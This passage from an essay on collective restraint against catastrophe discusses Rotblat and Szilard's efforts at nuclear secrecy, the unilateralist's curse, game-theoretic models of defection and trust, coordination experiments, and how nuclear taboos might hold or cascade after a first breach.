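In early 1944 Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, at Los Alamos. The scale of the work persuaded him that Germany was unlikely to manage anything similar, and he resigned late that year when he learned that the Germans had given up their project. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls his departure far more complicated than Rotblat's own account, "but no less noble". Rotblat wrote in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (1996) that the German project had effectively collapsed by 1942. He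 and his colleagues had wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one, and he admitted that "we were wrong".

Bostrom and colleagues offer this as a possible example of the curse. Rotblat and Wertenstein had seen the same calculations and feared the same enemy, but only Rotblat was willing to act, and he did. But their statement that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" Britain's bomb project is probably too strong. Jack Harris, in a chapter of *Joseph Rotblat* (Braun, Hinde and colleagues, 2007), traces the project to Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, who calculated in Birmingham in February 1940 that an aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. In another chapter, Finney (2007) considers it unclear whether Rotblat gave Chadwick the idea or Chadwick already had it. Rotblat himself believed that he had started the British work and felt a special responsibility for it.

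If others would soon have reached the same point without him, his decision mattered less, but the general problem was worse. Britain's restraint depended on every physicist who could have made the suggestion not making it, and at least three were ready to make it within six months of the outbreak of war.

It is harder to say whether Rotblat misjudged. The German threat was much smaller than he had feared, but he could not have known that in 1939, and someone who reasons well from poor information can still mistake a harmful action for a beneficial one. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to tell whether his decision made the world worse. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the Pugwash disarmament conferences that he helped to found, quotes his 1985 memoir, where he wrote of facing a similar situation, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way". Good intentions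 and hindsight are therefore not much of a safeguard, since Rotblat could not promise to hold back after forty years of regret.

### Szilard's pact of silence

By the time Rotblat spoke to Chadwick, teams in Paris and New York had also made the discovery he had made in Warsaw. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how some of these scientists tried to keep the subject secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, led them.

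In March 1939 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University confirmed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia as the physicists finished writing up the results. Szilard wanted to withhold the papers. Fermi considered publication a basic duty of science, but after a long argument he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay printing.

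Szilard and his friends then approached other laboratories. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite doubting the plan would work. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was the main obstacle. It had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and it was now estimating how many, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely. In early April the team cabled that Szilard's proposal was reasonable but came too late, and Joliot decided to publish.

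The French physicists thought that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They believed in openness and doubted that so many people could keep a secret. They also feared losing credit and research money to competitors, so this was not purely a case of altruists misjudging. Their estimate, published on 22 April, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

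A second attempt at secrecy succeeded. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement that other countries needed to design a nuclear reactor. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, so they relied on a rare material that they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on nuclear fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on the subject, although it had no government authority.

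France was collapsing by the time Breit set up his system, and scientists who would have refused six months earlier were willing to cooperate. But his system was also better designed. Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree that secrecy was worthwhile, so the one that saw the least danger could decide for all of them. Under Breit's system, a committee decided whether to withhold each paper, and an author who disagreed would have had to find another way to publish.

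### Agents who correct for the curse

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics but points out that the agents in the model naively act on their own estimates without considering what it would mean if nobody else acted.

Suppose fifteen scientists could each publish the same potentially dangerous discovery. Publication is as likely to do good as harm, the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a discovery that is harmful to publish will come out almost 99 per cent of the time. But one scientist's choice makes a difference only if the other fourteen all stay silent. If they are following their own impressions, their silence means that all fourteen think publication would be harmful. One favourable impression cannot outweigh fourteen unfavourable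 ones, so a rational scientist stays silent too.

But if every scientist reasons this way and stays silent whatever they think, the others' silence is no longer evidence of anything, and each scientist again has reason to trust a favourable impression. The essay resolves this with an equilibrium in which a scientist with a favourable impression decides at random whether to publish. In this example, each such scientist publishes with a probability of about 15 per cent, and a harmful paper comes out about 43 per cent of the time. That is far less than 99 per cent, but a majority vote would make the same mistake less than 2 per cent of the time.

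Bostrom and colleagues had made much the same point about rational agents, and their higher bar for acting is one way to apply it. They doubted that real people could do the calculation, which requires at least a rough idea of how many others are in the same position. The essay is more hopeful, citing research that found firms bidding in American federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But those firms had money at stake and could learn from earlier auctions. A scientist deciding whether to release something uniquely dangerous may face that choice only once, without realizing that anyone else has faced it.

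### Institutions that catch mistakes

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the argument but asks how often it matters in practice. Someone who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing even if it shows signs of side effects, because later stages exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and society benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong also thought a single city was very unlikely to start cooling the planet against the wishes of the rest of the world, since countries have experience negotiating over such things.

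Good institutions raise q, the chance of stopping an attempted defection, so safety depends less on each individual judging correctly. This argument is strong for ordinary risks, but Armstrong himself names three areas where it fails: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. Societies build their safeguards largely in response to past accidents, and they have little experience of disasters that almost never happen. He gives the example of researchers who defended risky experiments on flu viruses by pointing to the usual internal reviews, which nobody had designed for a danger on that scale. A technology that could cause a global catastrophe may well fall into all three areas.

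### The benefits of acting alone

Another objection to the principle of conformity is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied nearly everyone around them. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak. If he had followed the principle and imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

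Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have made history go better. They suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes more readily than their failures, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public as well as officials. The second suggestion is a little too convenient, because someone who decides whose votes to count can usually get the result they want.

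Bostrom and colleagues' better reply is that other pressures have often held dissenters back. If fear of the Church or of colleagues made scholars far too timid, a bias towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right level of boldness. They think that scientists have become less timid since the Enlightenment and now win prizes for being original and first. The curse could therefore do more damage today than in the past.

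The historical record also consists mainly of acts that could do only limited harm. A society can let a hundred people try unpopular ideas and come out ahead if ninety-five fail and five succeed brilliantly. This policy stops making sense if one of the failures could kill a billion people, however well the other ideas turn out.

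## Defection for gain and from fear of others

An actor can mean no harm, judge the danger correctly and still defect, either because it stands to gain more than it expects to lose or because it fears that somebody else will defect and doesn't want to be the one who held back. A penalty can deter an actor tempted by gain, but one that is afraid needs a reason to trust the others. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, these are different games.

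### Gain at everyone's risk

Suppose ten chemical companies each earn $10 million a year. Each could switch to a cheaper process that adds $3 million to its yearly profit but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs each of the ten $100 million. Each switch therefore costs every company, including the one that switched, an average of $1 million a year. The table shows one company's average yearly profit in millions of dollars.

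| | All nine others hold back | All nine others switch |
|---|---|---|
| This company holds back | 10 | 1 |
| This company switches | 12 | 3 |

Switching earns the company $2 million more whatever the others do. But if all ten switch, each earns $3 million instead of $10 million.

This is a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, which is named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory partly for its possible use in nuclear strategy.

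The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between free riders, who enjoy what others provide without contributing, and foul dealers, who gain by hurting others. If safety requires everyone's restraint, a defector cannot free-ride on it, because defecting ends that safety. Defecting for gain then makes sense only if the harm is uncertain, comes later or falls mostly on other people. A company that knew the accident would happen this year would not give up $100 million to earn $3 million.

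States can face the same temptation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes land or raw materials so valuable that a large nuclear attack would bring great economic gains. He notes that some international relations scholars think conquest has become much less profitable in the post-industrial era, and that this has contributed a good deal to peace. If they are right, some of today's restraint depends on economic conditions that could change.

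The usual remedy is to make the defector pay for the damage. If a court charged the company that caused an accident for all ten companies' losses, switching would cost that company an average of $10 million a year, so none would switch. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to order it to.

### How much trust restraint requires

In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if and only if they are confident that the others will. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep hunting it, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. In the version below, defecting brings a fairly good result whatever the others do.

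| | All others hold back | At least one other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This actor holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This actor defects | 8 | 8 |

Nobody here is tempted to exploit the others, since an actor gets 10 when everyone holds back and only 8 if it defects while the others hold back. Everyone therefore holds back as long as they expect the others to. But if they expect the others to defect, they defect too, because holding back alone would leave them worse off.

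An actor that holds back gets 10 if all the others do too, and otherwise nothing. Its average result is therefore 10 times the chance that all the others hold back, which has to be at least 0.8 to match the 8 it can get by defecting. If it trusts each of the other N − 1 actors with the same probability r, and judges each one independently, it needs

r^(N − 1) ≥ 0.8

The middle column below gives the smallest r that satisfies this. The last column gives the result if defecting yielded only 2 instead of 8.

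| Actors | Trust needed in each other actor if defecting pays 8 | If defecting pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.836 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.984 |

With two actors, the amount of trust required depends heavily on how well defecting pays. With a hundred it is very high either way, because one doubtful actor among the other ninety-nine is enough to spoil the result. The encyclopedia gives the example of a lake that a single polluter would ruin. If each of many people is as likely to pollute as not, it remarks, "only a very trusting fool" would think it rational to hold back. (Independence again makes the requirement stricter. If the others always held back together or defected together, a trust of 0.8 would be enough for any number of actors.)

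Small doubts can have large effects near these limits. Suppose that ten actors face the first table, and each believes that every other has a 2 per cent chance of defecting no matter what. The chance that all nine others are peaceful is then 83 per cent, so holding back is worth 8.3 on average and every peaceful actor does it. If the suspicion rises to 3 per cent, the chance falls to 76 per cent, holding back is worth 7.6, and every peaceful actor does better by defecting. Even if the suspicion is accurate, there is about a 74 per cent chance that all ten were peaceful to begin with.

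The compounding formula took each actor's chance of defecting, p, as given. In an assurance game, p depends on what the actor believes about the others, including what it thinks they believe about everyone else. A change in those beliefs can raise p from almost zero to almost one, even if what each actor wants stays the same.

### The fear of striking second

International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bostrom describes a case from the Cold War. A state could protect its missiles from surprise attack by building many hardened silos. But enough missiles to survive an attack might also be enough to destroy the other side's missiles in a single strike, so the other side would have more reason to fear a crisis, even if the silos were built for defense.

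His "safe first strike" scenario, in which whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed, is an extreme case of this. The invented payoffs below show why it is so dangerous. If both sides rush to attack, each has an even chance of being first, so its payoff is halfway between those for striking first and being struck.

| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
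| Attack, if the victim cannot hit back | 8 | 4 |
| Attack, if the victim can hit back | 1 | 0.5 |

A leader with these payoffs would much rather have peace than a successful attack. But if the victim cannot hit back, the leader does better by attacking once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds one in three. If the victim can hit back, that threshold rises to about 95 per cent.

Suppose two leaders each think there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will attack. Neither could hit back if attacked, but both wait. Then a faulty radar reading convinces one leader that the chance is 40 per cent. The other hears about the reading and knows it is false, but still has reason to attack, because the first leader is now frightened and likely to attack. Fear can give both leaders reason to attack even if neither suspects the other of malice.

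Many nuclear strategists believe that the United States and the Soviet Union escaped this danger by the mid-1960s, when each had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Before that, according to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines helped most, because an attacker had little hope of finding them all. For a time, the United States also kept some bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. These forces reduced what a frightened leader could gain by attacking first, whether or not they are the reason nuclear weapons went unused.

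Fear can also lead people to accept a risk to themselves. In 1942 scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1 per cent chance of ending all life and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway in case Hitler was willing to take the chance.

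### Groups and pairs in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people fail to cooperate even when nobody can gain from the failure. The best-known test is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991) describes the design and results.

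Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played ten rounds of a game without talking to one another. In each round, every student chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for an amount of effort. Each student earned 60 cents per round, plus 20 cents times the smallest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the students learned the smallest number.

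This is a weakest-link problem and also an assurance game, since a student who expects everyone else to choose 7 earns most by choosing 7 too. If anyone who does not choose 7 chooses 1, then choosing 7 earns more on average than choosing 1 only if there is at least an even chance that all the others choose 7. A student in a group of fifteen would therefore have to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other fourteen, compared with 50 per cent sure of the other student in a pair.

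The students' first choices varied widely, but cooperation then broke down. By the tenth round 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1, and it was the most common choice in every session. In some sessions the experimenters then removed the charge for high numbers, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. 84 per cent chose it immediately, and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. When the charge came back, 84 per cent of the students went down to 1 within five rounds. They had evidently understood the game, but after several rounds of almost complete cooperation they still didn't trust the group once choosing a high number was risky again.

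Pairs behaved very differently with the same payoffs. When the same two students stayed together, 90 per cent of pairs reached 7 within seven rounds, but choices drifted without a clear trend when partners changed every round.

Harrison and Hirshleifer's finding that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule is consistent with this. The Texas students chose low numbers because they feared someone else might, not to free-ride.

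Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, surveyed the many experiments that followed. Several teams reproduced the collapse with groups of 6 to 14. Others prevented it by letting people talk, having them play more rounds for smaller stakes, or making the safe choice less attractive. In one experiment, groups that began small and grew slowly kept cooperating as long as each newcomer knew the group's history. Another used a two-player game with payoffs proportional to the 10, 0 and 8 above. Failure was widespread when the players could not communicate and still significant when only one could send a message, but it disappeared when both could. Devetag and Ortmann concluded that such failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

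Talk helps only if there is reason to believe it. In the two-player game with payoffs of 10, 0 and 8, a player who means to defect gets 8 whatever the other does, and so has no motive to lie. But in games where a defector gets more if the other player cooperates, a player who means to defect gains by promising to cooperate. The survey reports evidence that messages are less useful in these games. A situation in which a first strike is safe is one such game, because an attacker does best against an enemy who waits. A government planning to attack would therefore offer the same assurances as a peaceful one.

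### Known and unknown thresholds

In the Texas game, one low choice limited everyone's pay. With many shared dangers, though, some people can do less if others do more, as long as the total effort is large enough. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on this type of danger in 2008, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its design. Each of six people received €40, and the group had ten rounds to collect €120. In each round a player could give nothing, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, the experimenters spent the money on a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone had a chance of losing what they had left, which was 90 per cent in some groups, 50 per cent in others and 10 per cent in the rest.

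An equal share of the target was €20, which left each player €20 to keep. A player who gave nothing in a group that failed would keep €4 on average if the risk was 90 per cent, €20 if it was 50 per cent and €36 if it was 10 per cent. So only the groups facing a 90 per cent risk had a clear financial reason to reach the target, and only about half of them did. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people gave more when the risk was higher, but most groups narrowly missed the target. A near miss is the worst result, because the players have given most of the money needed and still face the full risk.

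Each player in this game can hope that others will make up the shortfall. Nobody can make up for a defection when one is enough for disaster, so the experiment is weaker evidence about universal restraint than the Texas one. It does show that a large, known and shared danger may not be enough to make six people cooperate. Communication seems to help here too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a later experiment, players who could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects achieved better outcomes, although the committed free riders did not change their behaviour.

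The players in Milinski's game knew how much they had to collect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) mainly examines what happens when people don't know where the danger begins. When groups in the experiments knew the threshold, they were almost certain to avoid the catastrophe. They did about as well when they knew the threshold but not how bad crossing it would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

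Uncertainty about how much countries must do to avoid a disaster can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, ten countries must together cut pollution by 100 units to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them $50 billion, and each unit costs the country that cuts it $1 billion. If they have agreed to cut exactly 100 units, a country that cuts one fewer saves $1 billion but loses $50 billion, so none of them has a reason to cheat. Now suppose that the required cut could be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with every value equally likely. Cutting one unit fewer then saves a country $1 billion and adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, which costs it an average of $0.5 billion. Every country therefore has a reason to cut less, even though each missing unit costs the ten of them an average of $5 billion in total.

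If the range were narrower than 50 units, skipping a unit would cost a country more than it saved, and full cooperation could hold again. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg derived a dividing line like this and tested it in the laboratory. Behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line, as they had predicted.

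These results are only partly encouraging for universal restraint. If everyone knows that a single act would be catastrophic, the threshold is as clear as it could be. But actors often don't know which act would cause the catastrophe. After ten dangerous experiments or military provocations that did no harm, a laboratory or state can reasonably think that the next one will probably be safe too.

### From students to states

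A student in the Texas experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 for about two hours of play. We can't infer from the 72 per cent who ended up choosing 1 that 72 per cent of governments would break an agreement. Devetag and Ortmann complain that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their games resemble anything outside the laboratory.

The comparisons between treatments are more informative than the percentages. The large groups and the fixed pairs had the same payoffs and came from the same pool of students, yet only the large groups collapsed. This could happen without anyone being greedy, stupid or malicious, so a shared interest in restraint is probably not enough to ensure it. We cannot infer from the experiments how often states would fail in the same way.

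States are better placed to cooperate than the students were, because they can negotiate for years, watch one another and build up a history, and there are often only a few of them. Devetag and Ortmann base their optimism on such differences, since most of the changes that restored cooperation in the laboratory also made the games more realistic.

But unlike states facing a catastrophe, the students could fail and try again. The fixed pairs took up to seven rounds to reach a high level of cooperation, and a bad round on the way cost them a few cents. In the large groups, the first choices were already widely spread. If a single low number had meant disaster, the game would have ended in the first round, before anyone could learn from it.

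### When repetition sustains restraint

The ten chemical companies face their choice every year, so a company that switches has to consider how the others will respond. Suppose each company holds back as long as all the others have, and switches for good once any other company has switched. The first company to switch earns $12 million that year and $3 million in every later year, instead of $10 million every year, so it gains $2 million once and then loses $7 million a year.

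Whether that deters it depends on how much it cares about the future. Write δ for the value it places today on a dollar of next year's profit. Holding back is the better choice if

7δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which requires δ to be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. The same δ can stand for the chance that the companies will still be dealing with one another next year. Most businesses are far more patient than this. But a ruler about to lose power, or a state that expects to be conquered, may care very little about next year. And if everyone knows in advance which year will be the last, the threat can unravel completely. Nobody can be punished after the last year, so everyone defects in it. That leaves nothing to lose by defecting in the year before, and the same reasoning runs back to the beginning.

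Defection also has to be visible. If the other companies took five years to notice, the defector would earn five years of extra profit, and δ would have to be at least 0.74. If they took ten years, δ would have to be at least 0.86. Inspection can shorten the delay.

Mistaken accusations are also a danger. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for computer programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. "Tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both. But if two such programs each make the wrong move even 1 per cent of the time, one slip starts a long exchange of retaliation, and over a long game they do no better than if they chose at random. When errors are rare, a more forgiving rule usually does better. Such a rule has to tolerate an occasional defection, so it is no use when the first defection could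 kill a billion people.

Finally, the threat of punishment must be credible, meaning that the others would carry it out. The companies' threat is credible because once everyone expects the others to switch, switching is the most profitable response. But carrying it out would hurt the innocent as much as the guilty and raise the yearly chance of an accident from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. A fine or a trade embargo aimed only at the defector would be safer, though each company might then prefer to leave enforcement to the others.

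Even when all these conditions hold, repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Results in game theory known as folk theorems imply that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can settle into almost any amount of cooperation, including none. If every company expects all the others to switch every year, they will all switch, however patient they are.

Punishment also fails if the first defection is fatal. A state that destroys its only rival in a single attack has no later retaliation to fear from that rival. Punishment can still deter such an attack if the means of retaliation survive it, as missile submarines might. Other states can also punish preparations for an attack, such as a weapons test or a suspicious purchase, before it happens, but only if the preparations are large enough to notice.

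### When the defector would be ruined too

If a catastrophe would ruin the actor who caused it along with everyone else, that actor needs no threat of punishment to hold back. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries would gain enough by staying clear of a dangerous threshold, a treaty needs no other enforcement, because "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The same could be true of a pathogen that no country can keep out.

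In the assurance game, this amounts to lowering the payoff for defecting from 8 to zero. Holding back is then never worse than defecting, even for an actor who trusts nobody. This is a good argument, and it explains why a sane government would not release a disease that was certain to kill its own people. The Texas experiment gives it some support, because almost all the students chose 7 when a high number cost them nothing. But 4 per cent had not chosen 7 by the fifth round. That would be about three people for every five groups of fifteen, and in a weakest-link problem one person is enough to lower the whole group's result.

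The payoff from defecting also has to be very close to zero if there are many actors. Suppose that defecting pays 0.1 instead of 8, perhaps because a few leaders could survive in a bunker. With two actors, each would need to be only 1 per cent confident that the other will hold back. With ten actors, each would need to be 60 per cent confident in each of the others, and with a hundred, 95 per cent. An actor who is convinced that disaster is coming anyway may defect for a very small advantage.

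Self-interest can restrain only actors who know that a catastrophe would ruin them. Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. A government could have launched a first strike believing that its own country would come through almost unharmed.

Self-interest does least to stop actors from taking small risks of shared ruin. If one of the chemical companies can earn an extra $3 million a year by risking an accident that would cost it $100 million, the gain is worth a yearly risk of up to 3 per cent. The accident would cost the ten companies $1 billion in total, so for the group the gain is worth a risk of only 0.3 per cent. A self-interested company will therefore accept risks between 0.3 and 3 per cent that leave the group worse off. If billions of people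 shared the loss, the largest risk worth taking for everyone could be millions of times smaller than the largest risk worth taking for the company alone.

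## What happens after the first breach

The compounding formula covers events only up to the first defection. That makes sense for a disease that kills nearly everyone, since a second release would hardly matter. But after a breach that the world survives, such as the destruction of a single city, the danger depends on whether everyone else keeps holding back.

Suppose again that each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon in any year. The chance that at least one does so in a decade is about 9 per cent. If a first use made governments more willing to use nuclear weapons and raised each state's yearly chance to 2 per cent, the chance of another use in the following decade would be about 84 per cent. If it horrified them and halved each state's yearly chance to 0.05 per cent, the chance of another use would be about 4 per cent.

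### One person's threshold

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with a threshold of 1, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

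If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

Write F(x) for the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) for the share rioting at step t. The share rioting at the next step is then

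r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread of the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. So a tiny change can decide the outcome even in a crowd without a neat row of dominoes, and someone who knew only how willing people were on average could not predict it.

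Suppose that each of the nine nuclear-armed states becomes willing to use a nuclear weapon once a certain number of the others have, and that these thresholds run from 0 to 8. One state uses a nuclear weapon, a second concludes that such weapons are now acceptable, and eventually all nine use them. Each step could take decades, because a state that is willing to use a nuclear weapon still has to be in a war to do so. If the state with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, no state would follow the first. Stopping a cascade may therefore depend mostly on the one or two governments most willing to follow. But nobody knows which governments those are, and a government that has never faced the choice may not know its own threshold.

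States also give more weight to some actors than to others. Granovetter allowed for this in his model of riots by counting each friend as two people. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, someone who joins only when at least half the crowd is rioting stays out. But if he has 20 friends there and 15 of them are rioting, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. India would presumably give more weight to a Pakistani nuclear attack than to a North Korean one.

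The model's main limitation here is that thresholds never change. In a riot, each new participant makes arrest less likely for the next. But after a nuclear attack, the other states might ruin the attacker, and governments that had been willing to go second might then wait for five others to go first. The model can't represent a norm that grows stronger after someone breaks it. It also describes only imitation, so it doesn't cover a state that fires back in retaliation.

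### "No gas" and "some gas"

How a breach affects other states' thresholds depends partly on the rule it breaks. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that some rules are much easier to keep than others because everyone can recognise them. In a book passage reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he compared a rule of "no gas", which is simple and unambiguous, with one of "some gas", which leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. The second rule could mean using poison gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning.

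This matters most to enemies who cannot negotiate. Each has to guess which rule the other is following, and "no gas" is the obvious guess. Any use of gas clearly breaks that rule, whereas two armies that had settled on "only a little gas" could each believe the other had cheated.

Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. By about 1960, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so destructive power no longer separated the two. Some military planners wanted to treat the small ones as ordinary weapons. Their opponents replied that once armies used any nuclear weapon, they would have no natural place to stop, and some compared using a small one to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink.

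Critics had the same worry about the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings. They feared that armies would be tempted to use it because it was relatively mild, and that this would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. In the 1970s, American arms controllers even dismissed a proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. As far as Schelling could tell, they thought that "even 'good' thermonuclear explosions were bad" and should stay that way.

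Enemies can respect a clear limit even when it looks absurd from outside. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airfields in China, on the understanding that Chinese attacks came from North Korea. Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

A clear line helps less once somebody has crossed it. If a state used one small nuclear weapon against a fleet, "no use" would no longer describe how states behave. Any replacement, such as "only at sea" or "only against troops", would be a rule of the "some gas" type. Schelling asked whether the tradition could have recovered from an earlier breach. If Richard Nixon had used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, would the Soviet Union have held back in Afghanistan, or Israel in the 1973 war? He answered that "we do not know". Nuclear use might have repeated the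 horror of Hiroshima and strengthened the inhibition. Or the weapons might have proved militarily effective, especially against an enemy who had none, and come to seem a way of saving lives.

Schelling thought much might have depended on whether the user kept to military targets or was plainly defending itself. If so, a careful first use that won a battle and killed few civilians could weaken restraint more than a massacre would.

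### Quester's seven kinds of nuclear use

In *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken*, the political scientist Quester (2005) tried to work out what the world would do after a nuclear attack. He put the chance of reaching 2045 without one at up to three in five. At three in five, the risk would be about 1.3 per cent a year if it were constant. He thought the most likely cases were a war between India and Pakistan, an attack by North Korea and a terrorist attack on the United States.

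If two nuclear-armed states were at war, they might keep fighting after the first nuclear explosion until one side had no weapons or no cities left, or the destruction might shock them into a ceasefire. Quester found support for both outcomes in history. The armies of the First World War could not stop once they had begun, but fear of nuclear weapons has made governments cautious for decades, and the sight of one ruined city might make them more cautious.

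Other countries' reactions would depend on the target and the circumstances of the attack. Quester expected more outrage over a destroyed city than over a sunk warship, and more still if the city were Japanese, because Japan has suffered nuclear attacks before. He thought people would be less shocked if the attack repelled an invasion, or if it came late in a war that had already caused hundreds of thousands of casualties.

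| What happens | What Quester thought might help or follow |
|---|---|
| It is unclear whether the attack was nuclear, as when conventional bombs hit a nuclear power plant | Governments could agree that it didn't count, to keep the taboo alive |
| The weapon kills few or no civilians, as when a nuclear warhead destroys an incoming missile | They could redefine the taboo to permit such uses |
| Responsibility is uncertain, because of an accident, insubordination or terrorism | Sharing the technology for keeping warheads under control might reduce the danger beforehand |
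| A government causes great destruction and the world acquiesces | Many other governments would want nuclear weapons and might use them |
| A "rogue state" causes great destruction and the world punishes it | The taboo might come out renewed |
| Two states destroy each other's cities | Outsiders might have to end the war first and leave punishment aside |
| The attacker still has a large nuclear force | Cold War writing on limited nuclear war might apply |

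The fourth and fifth rows can describe the same attack followed by different responses. Quester thought that resolute punishment could strengthen the norm, especially if the attacker lost the battle or territory it was fighting for. The problem in the last row is that a state with a thousand warheads left is harder to punish than one that has used its only two. The hopeful outcome is therefore most plausible when the attacker is weak.

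His suggestion for the second row is also doubtful. An interceptor that kills nobody may be harmless in itself, but once the taboo has an exception for harmless uses, people can argue that other uses are harmless too. Pretending that an ambiguous event never happened at least keeps the rule at "no use".

Quester looked at two other patterns of restraint as precedents and concluded that single violations had not ended them. Britain and Argentina fought at sea over the Falkland Islands in 1982 after a long period without naval battles, and no wave of naval wars followed. India and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and by the time he wrote, other states had not rushed to acquire them. Only North Korea has since joined the states that have tested a nuclear weapon.

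That is encouraging, but Granovetter's model shows that a few calm aftermaths are compatible with a very unstable situation. In a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, about 37 per cent of random crowds of 100 would contain nobody willing to start one. Another 14 per cent would contain one person who would start a riot and nobody who would join a lone rioter. More than half of all crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

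### A hundred years of banning chemical weapons

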